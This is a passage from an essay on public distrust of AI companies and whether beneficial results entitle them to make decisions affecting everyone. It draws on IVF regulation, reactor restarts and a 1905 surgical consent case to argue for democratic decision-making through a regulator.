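The effects of distrust therefore depend heavily on whether people have an effective way to act on it. When Congress is deadlocked, worried voters can still go to a zoning meeting and press their town to block a data centre, but the town cannot inspect a model. Low trust is most useful where people can make specific demands through a regulator, a court or an election, and most harmful where they can only refuse. This is a reason for the United States to set up an AI regulator before trying to raise trust.

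### Results and the right to decide

Amodei's claim also raises the question of whether good results would entitle AI companies to make decisions that affect everyone. The case for such "output legitimacy" starts with how people behave. Americans accepted IVF without a strong regulator, and Japanese support for restarting reactors rose with energy prices while trust in the power companies stayed low. Public consultation often did less to win acceptance, as with Britain's national debate on GM food and the hearings on American reactors. Hearings also attract people with spare time and strong opinions. Future patients who would benefit from a cure cannot attend because they do not yet know who they are, and they will hardly care how many consultations came first if the drug works.

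Benefiting someone does not make up for lacking the right to act. In 1905 the supreme court of Minnesota considered the case of Anna Mohr, who had agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear needed it more and operated on that one instead. The operation was skilful and successful, but the court ruled it unlawful because she had not consented to it.

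The possible defence that the companies do not operate on anyone, because customers choose to buy their products, covers only the customers. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has chosen to use it. If a hacker uses the same company's model to attack a hospital, the people who depend on that hospital never chose the risk and may get none of the benefit. It is also hard to say what counts as a good result without asking the people affected. A company might be proud of a cure that only the rich can afford, or of a rise in output that puts a town out of work.

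Another limit of results is that they can justify a decision only after someone has made it, and AI companies are already deciding how much risk other people should bear. Britain's Parliament decided who could license IVF and embryo research while much of the benefit was still only promised, and opponents had a vote. Americans have not yet had a comparable decision about AI, and a cure that arrives in ten years could not provide one for the choices companies are making now.
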